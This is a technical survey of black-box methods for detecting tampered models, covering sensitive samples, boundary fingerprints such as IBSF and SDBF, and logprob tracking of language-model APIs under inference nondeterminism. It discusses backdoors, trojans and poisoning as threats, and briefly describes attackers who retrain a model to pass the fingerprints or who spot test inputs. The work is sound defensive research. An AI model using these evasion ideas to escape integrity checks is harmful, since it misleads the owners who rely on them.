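In these results, a short ranked list of labels detected every alteration with one image, while probabilities for all the classes missed compression in 28.79% of trials because they were rounded to two decimal places. Suppose the three leading classes have probabilities of 0.9990, 0.0006 and 0.0004, and an alteration swaps the last two. The top-3 list changes, but the rounded probabilities are 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00 before and after. He and colleagues likewise attribute the small benefit of probabilities on the traffic-sign network to values so low that they round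 to zero. Unrounded probabilities also contain the ranking, so they could not have done worse than the list.

With three images, a test for compression that used the label and its top-1 probability to two decimals missed 12.06% of cases, while one that used the label alone missed only 4.77%. This result is harder to explain, because extra output cannot make a test less sensitive if the images stay the same, since the verifier could ignore it. He and colleagues point out that most of the top-1 probabilities round to 100%. That would explain the result if they compared only the probabilities and not the labels, because a classifier that had switched from 100% for one class to 100% for another would then have passed. A verifier who receives the label and its probability should compare both.

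Returning more than a label saves only a few queries. For compression, bringing the missing rate below 1% takes five images with labels, three with two-decimal probabilities, or one with a top-3 list. Replacing ordinary photographs with sensitive samples saved more than a hundred queries. The label of a well-chosen image already reveals so much that a more detailed output adds little, at least for alterations this large. The difference should grow for smaller alterations, because a label changes only once the alteration exceeds the margin. He and colleagues did not test this, and none of their output formats had more than two decimals.

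### How far the results reach

The missing rates in the conference paper measure how often a set of images fails to detect a particular altered model, so they do not give the probability of missing a new attack. The paper lists only one altered model for each of the four attacks. He and colleagues also report that four images reduce the missing rate for the trojan to one in 100 million, based on 100 million repetitions. At 3.2 seconds per image, generating even one new image for each repetition would have taken about ten years on their server, so the repetitions must have reused a much smaller set of images.

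The alterations also had fairly large effects. Even compression, the least visible of them, changed the labels of several percent of ordinary photographs. The networks had at most 16 layers, and the attack techniques date from 2018 or earlier. In a more general test, reported in the preprint, He and colleagues added random noise to a chosen share of the weights in the one-layer face classifier. When they changed 1% of the weights, the fingerprint detected more than 95% of the alterations. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and weaker noise would have been harder to detect. A one-layer network also has no earlier layers where a change could go undetected.

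Most real networks have earlier layers, but the search ignores their weights. He and colleagues justify this by arguing that every existing attack has to modify the last layer, and that the output is most sensitive to that layer. The search therefore doesn't optimize for detecting an attacker who retrains only the earlier layers. The test might still detect such an attack, because changes in the earlier layers also move the logits, which can flip the label of an image close to a tie. The published missing rates don't measure how often this would happen.

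An attacker who knows the method could also try to train the model to pass. In the conference paper, He and colleagues simulated an attacker who generated sensitive samples from the intact model and then fine-tuned the altered one on them, while the owner tested with different images. The extra training made the alteration easier to detect because it moved the weights further from the original. With one test image, the missing rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the attack that turns STOP into any other sign, and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the attack that turns it into a speed limit. The result doesn't cover an attacker who has obtained the owner's actual test images.

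The guarantee of zero false alarms from He and colleagues assumes that the provider's computer reproduces the owner's calculation exactly. Docena, Wahl and colleagues dispute the guarantee in *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021) because different hardware and compilers can round intermediate results differently. The discrepancies are usually tiny, but sensitive samples often lie near a tie between labels, where even a tiny one can change the label returned. For the same reason, verifiers who compare probabilities need to allow a tolerance.

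### Other ways to find the images

Docena and colleagues build such a tolerance into the search. They treat a change of less than one percentage point in the output probability as harmless. They look for any image whose probability a suspected attack would change by more than that, rather than the most sensitive image possible.

To find one, they use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions describe the network's calculations, the permitted changes to a natural photograph, and the changes that a trojan would probably make to the last layer's weights. In their experiment, they assumed that the attacker would increase 30% of these weights by 0.05 to 0.25 and reduce the rest or leave them unchanged. They required the image's logit to rise by at least 1, which for their starting photograph raises the probability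 by about 1.3 percentage points.

Docena and colleagues tried this on a small network that distinguishes STOP signs from speed limits in greyscale pictures of 14 by 14 pixels. The solver found a suitable image in about a minute. When they gave the image to a copy of the network with a trojan, the output probability changed by 7.44 percentage points. To check for false alarms, they compared the unaltered model with its weights stored in 16 bits and in 32 bits. The probability changed by only 0.0007 points, about 10,000 times less, so a threshold of one point easily separated the two cases.

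This experiment treated the 16-bit version as a harmless variation, whereas He and colleagues treated their 8-bit version as an attack, though both changes reduce the precision of the weights. A verifier who reads probabilities can set the threshold according to how much lost precision is acceptable, but one who reads labels can adjust the check only by choosing different images.

Gradient ascent can get stuck at an image that is better than its immediate neighbours but worse than others further away. It also requires the permitted images to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted images must also be permitted. A constraint solver has neither limitation, and given enough time it either finds a suitable image or proves that none exists. But each neuron can be active or inactive, so the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. Docena and colleagues speed up the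 search by first assuming that each neuron behaves as it usually does on the training pictures, then dropping these assumptions one by one, starting with the least reliable. The method worked on five of six small networks, the largest with layers of 60, 40, 20 and 1 neurons, but ran out of resources on one with layers of 90, 60, 30 and 1. In one of the five, the trojan changed the probability by only 2.49 points, which would rarely be enough to change a label.

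Bayesian optimisation is another way to avoid getting stuck. It evaluates the objective for a few inputs, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses that model to choose the next input. It works poorly with thousands of pixels, so in *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (2019), Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder. This network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a picture. They then search over these lists instead of the pixels. They aim to detect an alteration without multiple queries, and they provide code that compares their image with random training images and with the method of He and colleagues. They returned to the approach in a journal article, *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization* (2022).

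*Neural-BO* (2023) uses the same objective as He and colleagues to test a new version of Bayesian optimisation. It shrinks pictures of handwritten digits to 7 by 7 pixels, searches over the 49 pixel values, and enlarges the result. The experiment used 1,000 altered models, each made by adding random noise to every weight, so its detection rate reflects differences between alterations as well as between images. The noise reduced average accuracy from 93% to 87.73%. With eight test images, top-1 labels revealed nearly 90% of the altered models. Since accuracy fell by about five percentage points, the altered models must have labelled at least 5% of ordinary pictures differently. By the detection formula, eight ordinary pictures would have revealed at least about 35% of the altered models.

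These methods change how the owner finds a sensitive image, but verifiers who see only labels may benefit more from a change to the objective itself. *SDBF*, a paper on label-only tests, reports that fingerprints that target the decision boundary directly, such as those of Bai, He and colleagues, clearly outperform fingerprints that maximise the gradient.

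## How can labels alone reveal a small change?

A verifier who sees only labels does best with inputs on which two or more classes nearly tie, because even a small alteration to the model can change the label. The methods published since 2019 differ in how they find such inputs, how many classes nearly tie, and how much access to the reference model they need.

### Trying out an alteration in advance

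The most direct way to find fragile pictures is to alter a copy of the model and see which labels change. Le Merrer and Trédan do this in one of the three algorithms they propose in *TamperNN*. The owner adds a small random number to every weight in the copy, runs both models on ordinary test pictures, and keeps the pictures they label differently. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, adding random numbers between −0.07 and 0.07 yielded just over 100 such pictures from a test set of 10,000.

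If a picture has a small margin, a small shift in the logits can change its label, whatever caused the shift. A picture whose label changes under random changes to the model therefore has a good chance of revealing a deliberate change too. But the algorithm can only choose among existing pictures, and few of them lie very close to the boundary.

*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called MiSentry, which also changes the pictures. (This is not the He who worked on sensitive samples.) *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it works. The owner prepares a collection of altered models and adjusts the pixels of a photograph so that the reference model's output differs as much as possible from theirs. The search uses meta-learning, a family of techniques for learning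 from many tasks in a way that carries over to new ones. Here, the new tasks are alterations that the collection doesn't contain.

MiSentry also keeps the entropy of the output within the range that ordinary photographs produce. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads probability across the classes. It is zero if one class has all the probability and log K if K classes share it equally. This limit makes the test pictures less conspicuous, but it probably also excludes some of the most fragile ones, since a tie between many classes has unusually high entropy.

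### Walking up to the boundary

Le Merrer and Trédan's second algorithm starts from an ordinary picture x and moves it a short way toward the boundary. It borrows a formula from the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to make adversarial examples:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

J measures the classifier's error on the picture, and its gradient ∇J gives how the error responds to each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel gets lighter or darker by the same amount, ε. An attacker picks a large ε to fool the classifier as often as possible. On the handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 causes errors on 97.5% of the pictures. Le Merrer and Trédan instead start with a low ε and raise it only until enough pictures have changed their label. Values between 0.04 and 0.14, depending on the network, changed the labels of at least 200 pictures out of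 10,000. If such a short step changes a picture's label, the step has crossed the boundary, so the new picture is close to it.

Le Merrer and Trédan tested fingerprints of 100 pictures on three digit networks, which they altered by quantisation, fine-tuning, watermarking and flooring (setting small weights to zero). These alterations lowered accuracy by little more than one percentage point at most, and fewer than 2% of ordinary test pictures changed label. The pictures near the boundary were the most sensitive on average. On one network, 79% of them changed label after flooring and 86% after watermarking. The pictures selected by perturbing the weights were the least sensitive of the three kinds overall, although on another network half of them changed label after fine-tuning.

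The third algorithm, which makes each pixel black or white at random, performed second best even though it uses neither photographs nor the model. The idea is that an attacker who wants to preserve accuracy has to leave the boundary roughly in place around natural pictures, but has no reason to do so elsewhere. When Le Merrer and Trédan tried the random pictures on a trojaned digit classifier, about 46% changed label, compared with 5% of ordinary pictures. The detection formula gives ten random pictures a 99.8% chance of revealing the trojan, and ten ordinary ones a 42% chance. However, a provider could easily recognise a picture of pure noise as a test.

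Wang and colleagues' PublicCheck finds the boundary without using gradients or weights, so it can test a model whose internals are hidden or one that isn't a neural network. Like the Bayesian search of Kuttichira and colleagues, it uses an autoencoder to turn pictures into short lists of numbers and back. For handwritten digits, a list of about 20 numbers is enough. Training encourages each number to control one visible property, so a small change to the list gives a slightly different picture that still looks natural.

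The owner adds random noise to the list, rebuilds the picture and asks the model for its label. Suppose the model labels the picture a STOP sign at one strength of noise and a speed limit sign at a slightly greater one. The boundary must pass between the two pictures, so both are good candidates for the fingerprint. A filter then keeps the candidates that look smooth. Wang and colleagues report that their test detected every alteration they tried with fewer than ten queries. They also report that generating samples takes about one second, compared with 300 seconds for earlier methods based on adversarial examples.

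Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, see little practical benefit in a search that avoids the weights, because the owner has them anyway. This objection is sound for ordinary neural networks, but not for a model such as a decision tree, which has no gradients to follow. Bai, He and colleagues add that someone who can only query a model might unknowingly build the fingerprint from an altered version. They also found that the autoencoder left more noticeable traces than changes to individual pixels, such as a distorted eye in a photograph of a wolf.

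### Ties between more than two classes

If an input lies on the boundary between two classes, a small alteration to the model can only move its label from one to the other. The owner can also search for inputs on which three, ten or all of the classes tie. In *AID*, Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021) report that they needed at most four test inputs, which they call edge-points, to detect eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, without false alarms. According to Bai and colleagues, the search for edge-points minimises the variance of the logits, which is zero when all the classes have the same score.

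Bai and colleagues let the owner choose the number of classes, K. In their method, which they call IBSF, the owner takes an ordinary photograph x and, by default, the K classes to which the model gives the highest probabilities. The owner then looks for the small change to the pixels, Δx, that solves this problem:

maximise H_K(x + Δx) = −Σ p_i log p_i over the K chosen classes, subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

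Here p_i is the probability of class i for the changed photograph, and ‖Δx‖ is the overall size of the change. Bai and colleagues call H_K the partial Shannon entropy because it includes only the classes the owner chose. Like the search for sensitive samples, this one uses projected gradient ascent.

The clear photograph of the STOP sign from earlier has probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which give a partial entropy of 0.83 for K = 3. The blurred photograph has probabilities of 0.435, 0.413 and 0.152, which give 1.01. The maximum is log 3, or about 1.10, when each class has a third of the probability.

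The formula works slightly differently for K = 2. Each term −p log p is largest when p is about 0.37. Three or more classes cannot all have that much probability, so their sum is highest when they share the total equally. With only two classes, H_2 is highest when each has 37% and the remaining classes share the other 26%. Bai and colleagues intend the remaining classes to have probabilities near zero, which the objective does not quite achieve in this case. The two leading classes still tie, though, which is what matters for the label.

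A ten-class model has 45 possible pairs of classes but only one set of all ten, so a smaller K lets the owner spread the test inputs over more parts of the boundary. Bai and colleagues think this variety helps protect against an attacker who has obtained some of the fingerprint.

### Why more classes help

Bai and colleagues argue that the sensitivity of a test input increases with K. They measure the effect of tampering by the cross-entropy between the old output, p, and the new one, p + Δp:

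S = −Σ (p_i + Δp_i) log p_i

The analysis assumes that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction, so each Δp_i averages zero. The expected value of S is then the entropy of the original output, −Σ p_i log p_i. At a K-way tie this entropy is log K, so it is largest when all the classes tie.

The problem with this argument is that its result doesn't depend on Δp. The expected sensitivity is the same whether tampering moves the probabilities by 30 percentage points or by one. Even an unaltered model has a sensitivity of log K, because the cross-entropy of an output with itself is its entropy. The quantity therefore measures how undecided the classifier was before any tampering, rather than how strongly it reacts to a change.

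A correction is possible, though it does not come from Bai and colleagues. If one subtracts the entropy of the new output from the cross-entropy, the remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. For small changes it is approximately ½ Σ (Δp_i)²/p_i. Suppose that tampering adds an independent random amount with variance σ² to each of K tied logits, and that the other classes have negligible probability. The expected divergence is then

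½ σ² (1 − 1/K)

It still grows by a factor of 1.8 from K = 2 to K = 10, while log K grows by a factor of 3.3.

A simpler argument, which does not come from any of these papers either, deals with the label itself. Suppose that K classes tie exactly and that tampering treats them symmetrically. Each of them is then equally likely to have the highest score afterwards. The owner recorded one of the K labels, so the label stays the same with a probability of 1/K and changes with a probability of

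1 − 1/K

This is 50% for two classes, 75% for four, 90% for ten and 99.8% for 500. Most of the benefit comes from the first few classes.

Bai and colleagues tested IBSF on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against a targeted attack, which makes the model mislabel one particular picture. With a single test image, they detected the attack in 35.7% of trials at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10. The detection rate rose by a factor of 1.83, close to the 1.8 expected from the tie argument. Both rates were a little over 70% of their expected values. The close match could be partly luck, because it rests on only two numbers from one attack.

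Two factors can explain why the rates are lower than predicted. The search produces near ties, not exact ones, so the recorded class usually has a small lead that tampering must overcome. The targeted attack is also asymmetric because it pushes the model toward one particular label.

Small leads probably don't explain the whole shortfall. If the logits change by independent, normally distributed amounts, a lead small enough to give a rate of 35.7% at K = 2 would give about 80% at K = 10, but the actual rate was 65.2%. Ten-way ties may be less exact, since the search has to balance ten scores within the same limit on the pixels. Tampering may also move the logits of several classes together, which would leave fewer independent chances for the label to change.

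When nine classes are nearly tied with the recorded one, rounding differences between machines are also more likely to cause a false alarm, since any of the nine could overtake it. An owner can reduce this risk by running the candidate inputs on several machines and discarding any whose label varies.

### Steep boundaries

Two inputs can be equally close to a tie and still differ in how far an alteration moves their logits. *SDBF* (2025) presents a method for finding near ties that are also steep, meaning that the outputs respond strongly to changes in the model. As Hoque and colleagues give the objective, the owner takes the K highest logits, z_1 to z_K, and changes the picture to

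minimise Var(z_1, …, z_K) − λ √(z_1² + … + z_K²)

The variance is zero when the K logits are equal, so the first term leads the search to a tie, as in AID. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, favors large logits.

The second term favors large logits, probably because they usually come from strongly active neurons, which make the output more sensitive to the last layer's weights, as they do in sensitive samples. Large logits are not fragile in themselves, since adding the same number to every logit would improve the term without changing any probability or label.

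Suppose the two leading classes have logits of 4.10 and 4.00 for one photograph, and 12.10 and 12.00 for another. The margin is 0.10 in both cases, so IBSF rates the photographs equally if the other classes have negligible probability. If an attacker then increases all the last-layer weights for the second class by 1%, and the layer adds no constant, that class's logit rises to 4.04 for the first photograph, which keeps its label. For the second photograph it rises to 12.12, which changes the label.

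The method therefore combines closeness to a boundary with the sensitivity to weights that He, Zhang and Lee maximise in their sensitive samples, but it does not calculate gradients with respect to the weights. It also spreads the test images over different parts of the boundary. *SDBF* reports better detection than earlier label-only methods, with less computation.

### Which alterations are hardest to detect

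Bai and colleagues compared IBSF with sensitive samples and PublicCheck on three networks, one each for CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They made ten altered models for every type of tampering and ran 100 tests on each, drawing the test images at random from a pool of 1,000.

The two types of change that were hardest to detect each involved a single training picture. The targeted attack gave the picture the wrong label that was easiest for the model to reach and retrained only the last layer. The degradation attack gave a random picture a wrong label and retrained all the layers. Backdoors, pruning and flipping the model's most important bit were generally easier to detect, because they changed the model more.

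IBSF had its largest advantage on the hard cases. Its rate for the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 was 65.2%, 132% higher than PublicCheck's, so PublicCheck's rate must have been about 28%. At K = 2, IBSF and PublicCheck performed similarly, as expected, since both use boundaries between two classes. Sensitive samples did slightly better than IBSF at K = 2 against the trojan on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the trojan's strong effect on the last layer, whose weights the sensitive samples target. At K = 10, IBSF did better on these trojan tests too.

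With five test images, IBSF detected every type of tampering in all the tests, provided K was above 8 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs or above 6 for ImageNet. Sensitive samples and PublicCheck still missed some of the targeted and degradation attacks. IBSF's perfect score may partly reflect rounding or luck, because if one image detects the targeted attack 65.2% of the time, five independent images should miss it in about five of 1,000 tests.

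IBSF was also the fastest of the three. For a vision model with 306.5 million weights, it took 8.4 seconds to generate one test image, compared with 18.1 seconds for PublicCheck and 193.2 for sensitive samples. Sensitive samples take so long because the owner has to calculate how a gradient changes with each pixel, which means differentiating twice.

Bai and colleagues also simulated an attacker who generates 1,000 IBSF images and trains the altered model to give the original labels for all of them. After this training, none of these images revealed the tampering. When the verifier used new images, the detection rate fell by only about 10%, probably because images made from different photographs lie on different parts of the boundary.

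Some alterations are too small for any of these tests to detect. Le Merrer and Trédan gradually raised the threshold below which flooring sets a weight to zero in one of their digit networks. At 0.003, the weights had changed but accuracy was still 98.49%, and they treat the two versions as indistinguishable on the 10,000 test pictures. (Equal accuracy does not quite prove this, since a newly wrong label can offset a newly right one.) At 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, so at least two labels had changed, but neither the ordinary pictures used to check for alterations nor those chosen by perturbing the weights revealed the change.

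Tests on five larger networks, using photographs of faces, found a similar limit. Neither the chosen pictures nor ordinary ones revealed flooring at a threshold of 0.00001. At the next threshold tested, only the chosen pictures revealed the change. With stronger flooring, the chosen pictures changed label up to 15 times as often as ordinary ones.

### How the methods compare

Hoque and colleagues measured the flip rates of five methods under the same conditions. They paired each of three network designs with each of three sets of pictures and produced 30 altered models for each of the nine pairs. The alterations were fine-tuning of the last layer, targeted attacks, backdoors, bit flips, quantisation and pruning. They sent all 30 altered models for each pair 500 test inputs from each method and 500 ordinary pictures.

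The table shows the share of labels that changed and the number of queries needed, according to the detection formula, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

| Test inputs | Flip rate | Queries for a 95% chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 5 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 5 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 9 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 13 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 22 |
| Ordinary pictures | 7.1% | 41 |

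The two methods that aim for ties between several classes have the highest rates. Of these, SDBF, which also rewards large logits, has a modestly higher rate. These rates apply if the provider does not recognise the test inputs and answers every query with the altered model.

The query counts are approximate because each flip rate is an average over 270 altered models. The formula applies that average to every model, but some alterations change most labels and others hardly any. Suppose half of the altered models change 90% of the labels and the other half change 2%. The average is 46%, and the formula predicts that five queries will miss about 5% of the altered models. They would actually miss about 45%, because they would miss about 90% of the models in the second half. An owner worried about subtle tampering needs more queries than the table suggests, and can estimate the number from the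 flip rate for that kind of tampering alone.

The low rate for sensitive samples is surprising, because in the experiments by He, Zhang and Lee, compression changed their labels about 14 times as often as those of ordinary photographs. In the newer comparison, their labels changed less than twice as often. The networks in that comparison are larger, and changes in their earlier layers may matter more. Hoque and colleagues also describe a different objective for sensitive samples. It combines the log probabilities of a fixed group of classes into one number and maximises the gradient of that number, whereas He, Zhang and Lee add up the squared gradients of all the class probabilities. The comparison may therefore understate how well the original method would work on the same networks.

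## How can log probabilities reveal a change when they fluctuate between identical requests?

An unaltered language model often returns slightly different log probabilities when a user sends the same prompt twice. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and each token's log probability fluctuated around an average. To detect a change, a verifier therefore has to repeat the prompt and test whether the averages have moved by more than these fluctuations would cause.

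### Why identical requests give different numbers

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238 and rounds this to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

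A language model's logits come from many sums, and adding the numbers in a different order shifts the logits slightly. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes the explanation often given for why the order would change during text generation, which is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. On one GPU, the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

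Log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests mainly because of other users' requests. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on the GPU, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits the sum for one request among several cores, then adds their partial results. The two procedures round at different points and can give different totals. The server would return the same numbers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user controls only their own request.

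Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, list further causes of fluctuation, including the type of GPU, the kernels and the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. A large provider may send successive requests to different GPUs. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the other requests in the batch can also influence which parts process a token.

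*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The answers varied even though the models always chose the most likely token. The results were much more stable with 32-bit numbers than with the usual 16-bit ones, but 32-bit weights take twice as much memory.

### Removing the noise at its source

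A provider can keep other users' requests from affecting a request's log probabilities by using batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest operation to fix is attention, in which the model combines information from the earlier tokens. For 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the sum into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts if the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel always splits it into three parts of 256 and one of 232, because its part size is fixed at 256.

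This consistency makes the service slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a model with 8 billion parameters took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with vLLM, a common program for running language models, and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. The company says it has not yet heavily optimised its code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, another program for running language models, has since adopted the approach.

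If a provider used batch-invariant kernels, a verifier with the same model, software and type of GPU could check whether the numbers were identical. Karvonen and colleagues still expect verifiers to need statistical tests, because providers use many kinds of GPU and often write their own kernels. Even with batch-invariant kernels, a different GPU or software version can change the results.

### How large the fluctuations are

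Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these fluctuations in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, and processed each test question together with 1, 3, 7 or 15 others. They repeated every test 50 times and recorded the range of each probability (its highest value minus its lowest). They looked at the ten most likely tokens at each position and stopped at the first position where the answers diverged, because later probabilities would have depended on different preceding text.

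About 90% of these probabilities had a range below 0.01%, and roughly 1% had one that reached 5%. The low figures are somewhat misleading because most of the ten tokens had probabilities close to zero, and probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 fluctuated much more. The logits fluctuated by similar amounts whatever the probability, so Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to softmax.

If noise raises only one token's logit by a small amount d, the earlier formula gives an increase of about p(1 − p)d in that token's probability p and about (1 − p)d in its log probability. The table shows the effect when d = 0.1.

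| Probability | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 percentage points | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.099 |

The log probabilities of unlikely tokens show noise between identical requests as clearly as they show small changes to the model, so a verifier who uses them still has to measure that noise.

The fluctuations grew with the batch size. They were nearly the same across all four types of GPU, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei, and across four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model ran on a single GPU, and Fu and colleagues expect more variation when a model runs on several, as large commercial models do. A verifier should therefore estimate the noise by querying the service repeatedly rather than relying on published figures.

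### Labels fluctuate too

Returning only the top token hides most of the noise, except when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer, but at the next token, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and 80 of the full answers were distinct. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

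If a verifier used this near tie as a test, with "Queens" as the recorded answer, the unaltered model would cause a false alarm in 0.8% of requests. A prompt with a larger margin would prevent these false alarms but make the test less sensitive.

Suppose that noise shifts the margin m, the gap between the two leading logits, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. The table compares the chance of a flip on the unaltered model with the chance after two kinds of alteration, which add further random shifts with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.02. It uses the flip formula of Shewale and colleagues, Φ(−|m|/σ), where σ is the combined standard deviation of the noise and any alteration.

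| Margin | Unaltered model | Larger alteration (0.2) | Smaller alteration (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31% | 48% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 40% | 4% |
| 0.10 | Less than one in a million | 31% | 0.02% |

A margin of 0.10 works well for the larger alteration because it eliminates nearly all false alarms and still gives a 31% chance of detection per prompt. If the verifier asks only once, no margin works well for the smaller alteration, because an input close enough to the boundary to reveal such a small change also flips often due to noise.

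Repeating the prompt helps, because an alteration permanently shifts the gap between the top two tokens' log probabilities, whereas noise varies from request to request. Even at temperature zero, the verifier is then comparing how often each token is returned. If an alteration moves the gap from 0.01 to −0.01, the share of answers that differ from the original top token rises from 31% to 69%, which a few dozen requests would reveal.

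In their work on border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts that gave different top tokens at temperature zero, although in theory exact ties between logits should almost never occur. They attribute these ties to rounding and noise. They also warn that calibrating a test against hardware noise becomes more important as the test becomes more sensitive.

### Logprob tracking, step by step

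Chauvin and colleagues developed logprob tracking for services that return log probabilities. It compares two sets of answers to the same prompt, such as one from last week and one from today.

1. The verifier sends the prompt N times in each period and requests a single output token. Each answer includes a list of the most likely tokens with their log probabilities. The laboratory experiments used N = 10.
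2. The verifier makes a table with a row for each of the 2N answers and a column for every token that appears in any of them. If a token is missing from an answer, the verifier fills in the lowest log probability listed in that answer.
3. For each token i, the verifier calculates the mean log probability in the first period, a_i, and in the second, b_i.
4. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all n tokens: S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.
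5. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value of S at least this large.

The random draw adds no noise to this test, because the verifier uses the log probabilities and ignores which token the service drew.

The next table shows an invented example with two tokens and four repeats in each period.

| Repeat | "The", before | "A", before | "The", after | "A", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
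| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.56 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.16 | −0.54 | −1.13 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −1.22 | −0.57 | −1.08 |
| 4 | −0.51 | −1.18 | −0.55 | −1.09 |
| Mean | −0.505 | −1.190 | −0.555 | −1.100 |

The means differ by 0.05 for "The" and by 0.09 for "A", so S is 0.07. "The" is the top token in all eight answers, so a verifier who saw only labels would see no difference.

S is almost never zero, even if the model hasn't changed, because absolute differences can't cancel out. The permutation test shows how large S tends to be by chance. If the model is the same in both periods, it shouldn't matter which answers the verifier labels "before" and which "after". The verifier therefore shuffles all eight answers into two new groups of four and recalculates S. For instance, swapping the first answer from each period reduces the two differences to 0.02 and 0.04, and S to 0.03.

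There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two labelled groups of four. Only two of them, the original division and the same one with the labels reversed, give an S of at least 0.07. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%, which is below the usual significance level of 5%, so the verifier concludes that something has changed. With three repeats in each period there would be only 20 divisions, so the p-value could never fall below 10%, however large the change. For larger N there are too many divisions to try them all, so the verifier tries a random sample.

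A verifier that fills in missing values can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the service lists only two tokens per answer, and in the third answer after the change, "An" appears at −1.08 instead of "A". The verifier fills in −1.08 for "A" in that answer, and in the other seven answers it uses the value of "A" for the missing "An". The two columns are then identical, so S includes the same difference twice. This changes the weight of each token in S, but the permutation test is still valid because every regrouping uses the same filled-in values.

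### Why averaging works, and when it falls short

Suppose a token's log probability fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the fluctuations are independent, the mean of ten answers has a standard error of about 0.006, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.009. A permanent shift of 0.03 is only 1.5 times the standard deviation of a single answer, but more than three times the standard error of the difference.

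The choice of prompt matters much less for log probabilities than for labels. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, which was 33 tokens long, had an AUC only about 1% better than the single letter "x". Fine-tuning and quantisation usually change most of a model's weights, so they shift the probabilities for almost any prompt.

The permutation test assumes that the answers are interchangeable if the model has not changed. This may not hold if the verifier sends all ten requests within a second. They could be processed in the same batch on the same GPU and share a rounding error, so ten answers would contain little more information than one. If the next ten went to a different GPU, the test could report a change in an unaltered model. Spreading the requests over several hours reduces this risk. In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues simulated a busy server by mixing their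 16 test prompts with 48 random ones from real conversations, but they did not reproduce the variety of machines that a commercial provider may use.

### Testing every hour

At a significance level of 5%, the test gives a false alarm in about one of 20 comparisons if nothing has changed. That may be acceptable for a single test, but a verifier who tests one service every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year and should expect about 438 false alarms.

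A stricter significance level reduces the number of false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the verifier could divide the level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000057. But ten answers from each period can be divided into two groups of ten in only 184,756 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.000011. The test would never raise an alarm, even if the provider switched to a completely different model. With eleven answers from each period, the p-value could fall below the stricter level.

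A very small p-value also doesn't mean that the change is large. With enough answers, a verifier could detect a permanent shift, caused by a new GPU, that is too small for most users to care about.

For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a rule based on the size of S. They queried each endpoint (a model as offered by one provider) once an hour and compared the latest 24 answers with the 24 before them. They also calculated the running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 values. They reported a change only if S met two conditions:

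- It was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean.
- It was above 1.0.

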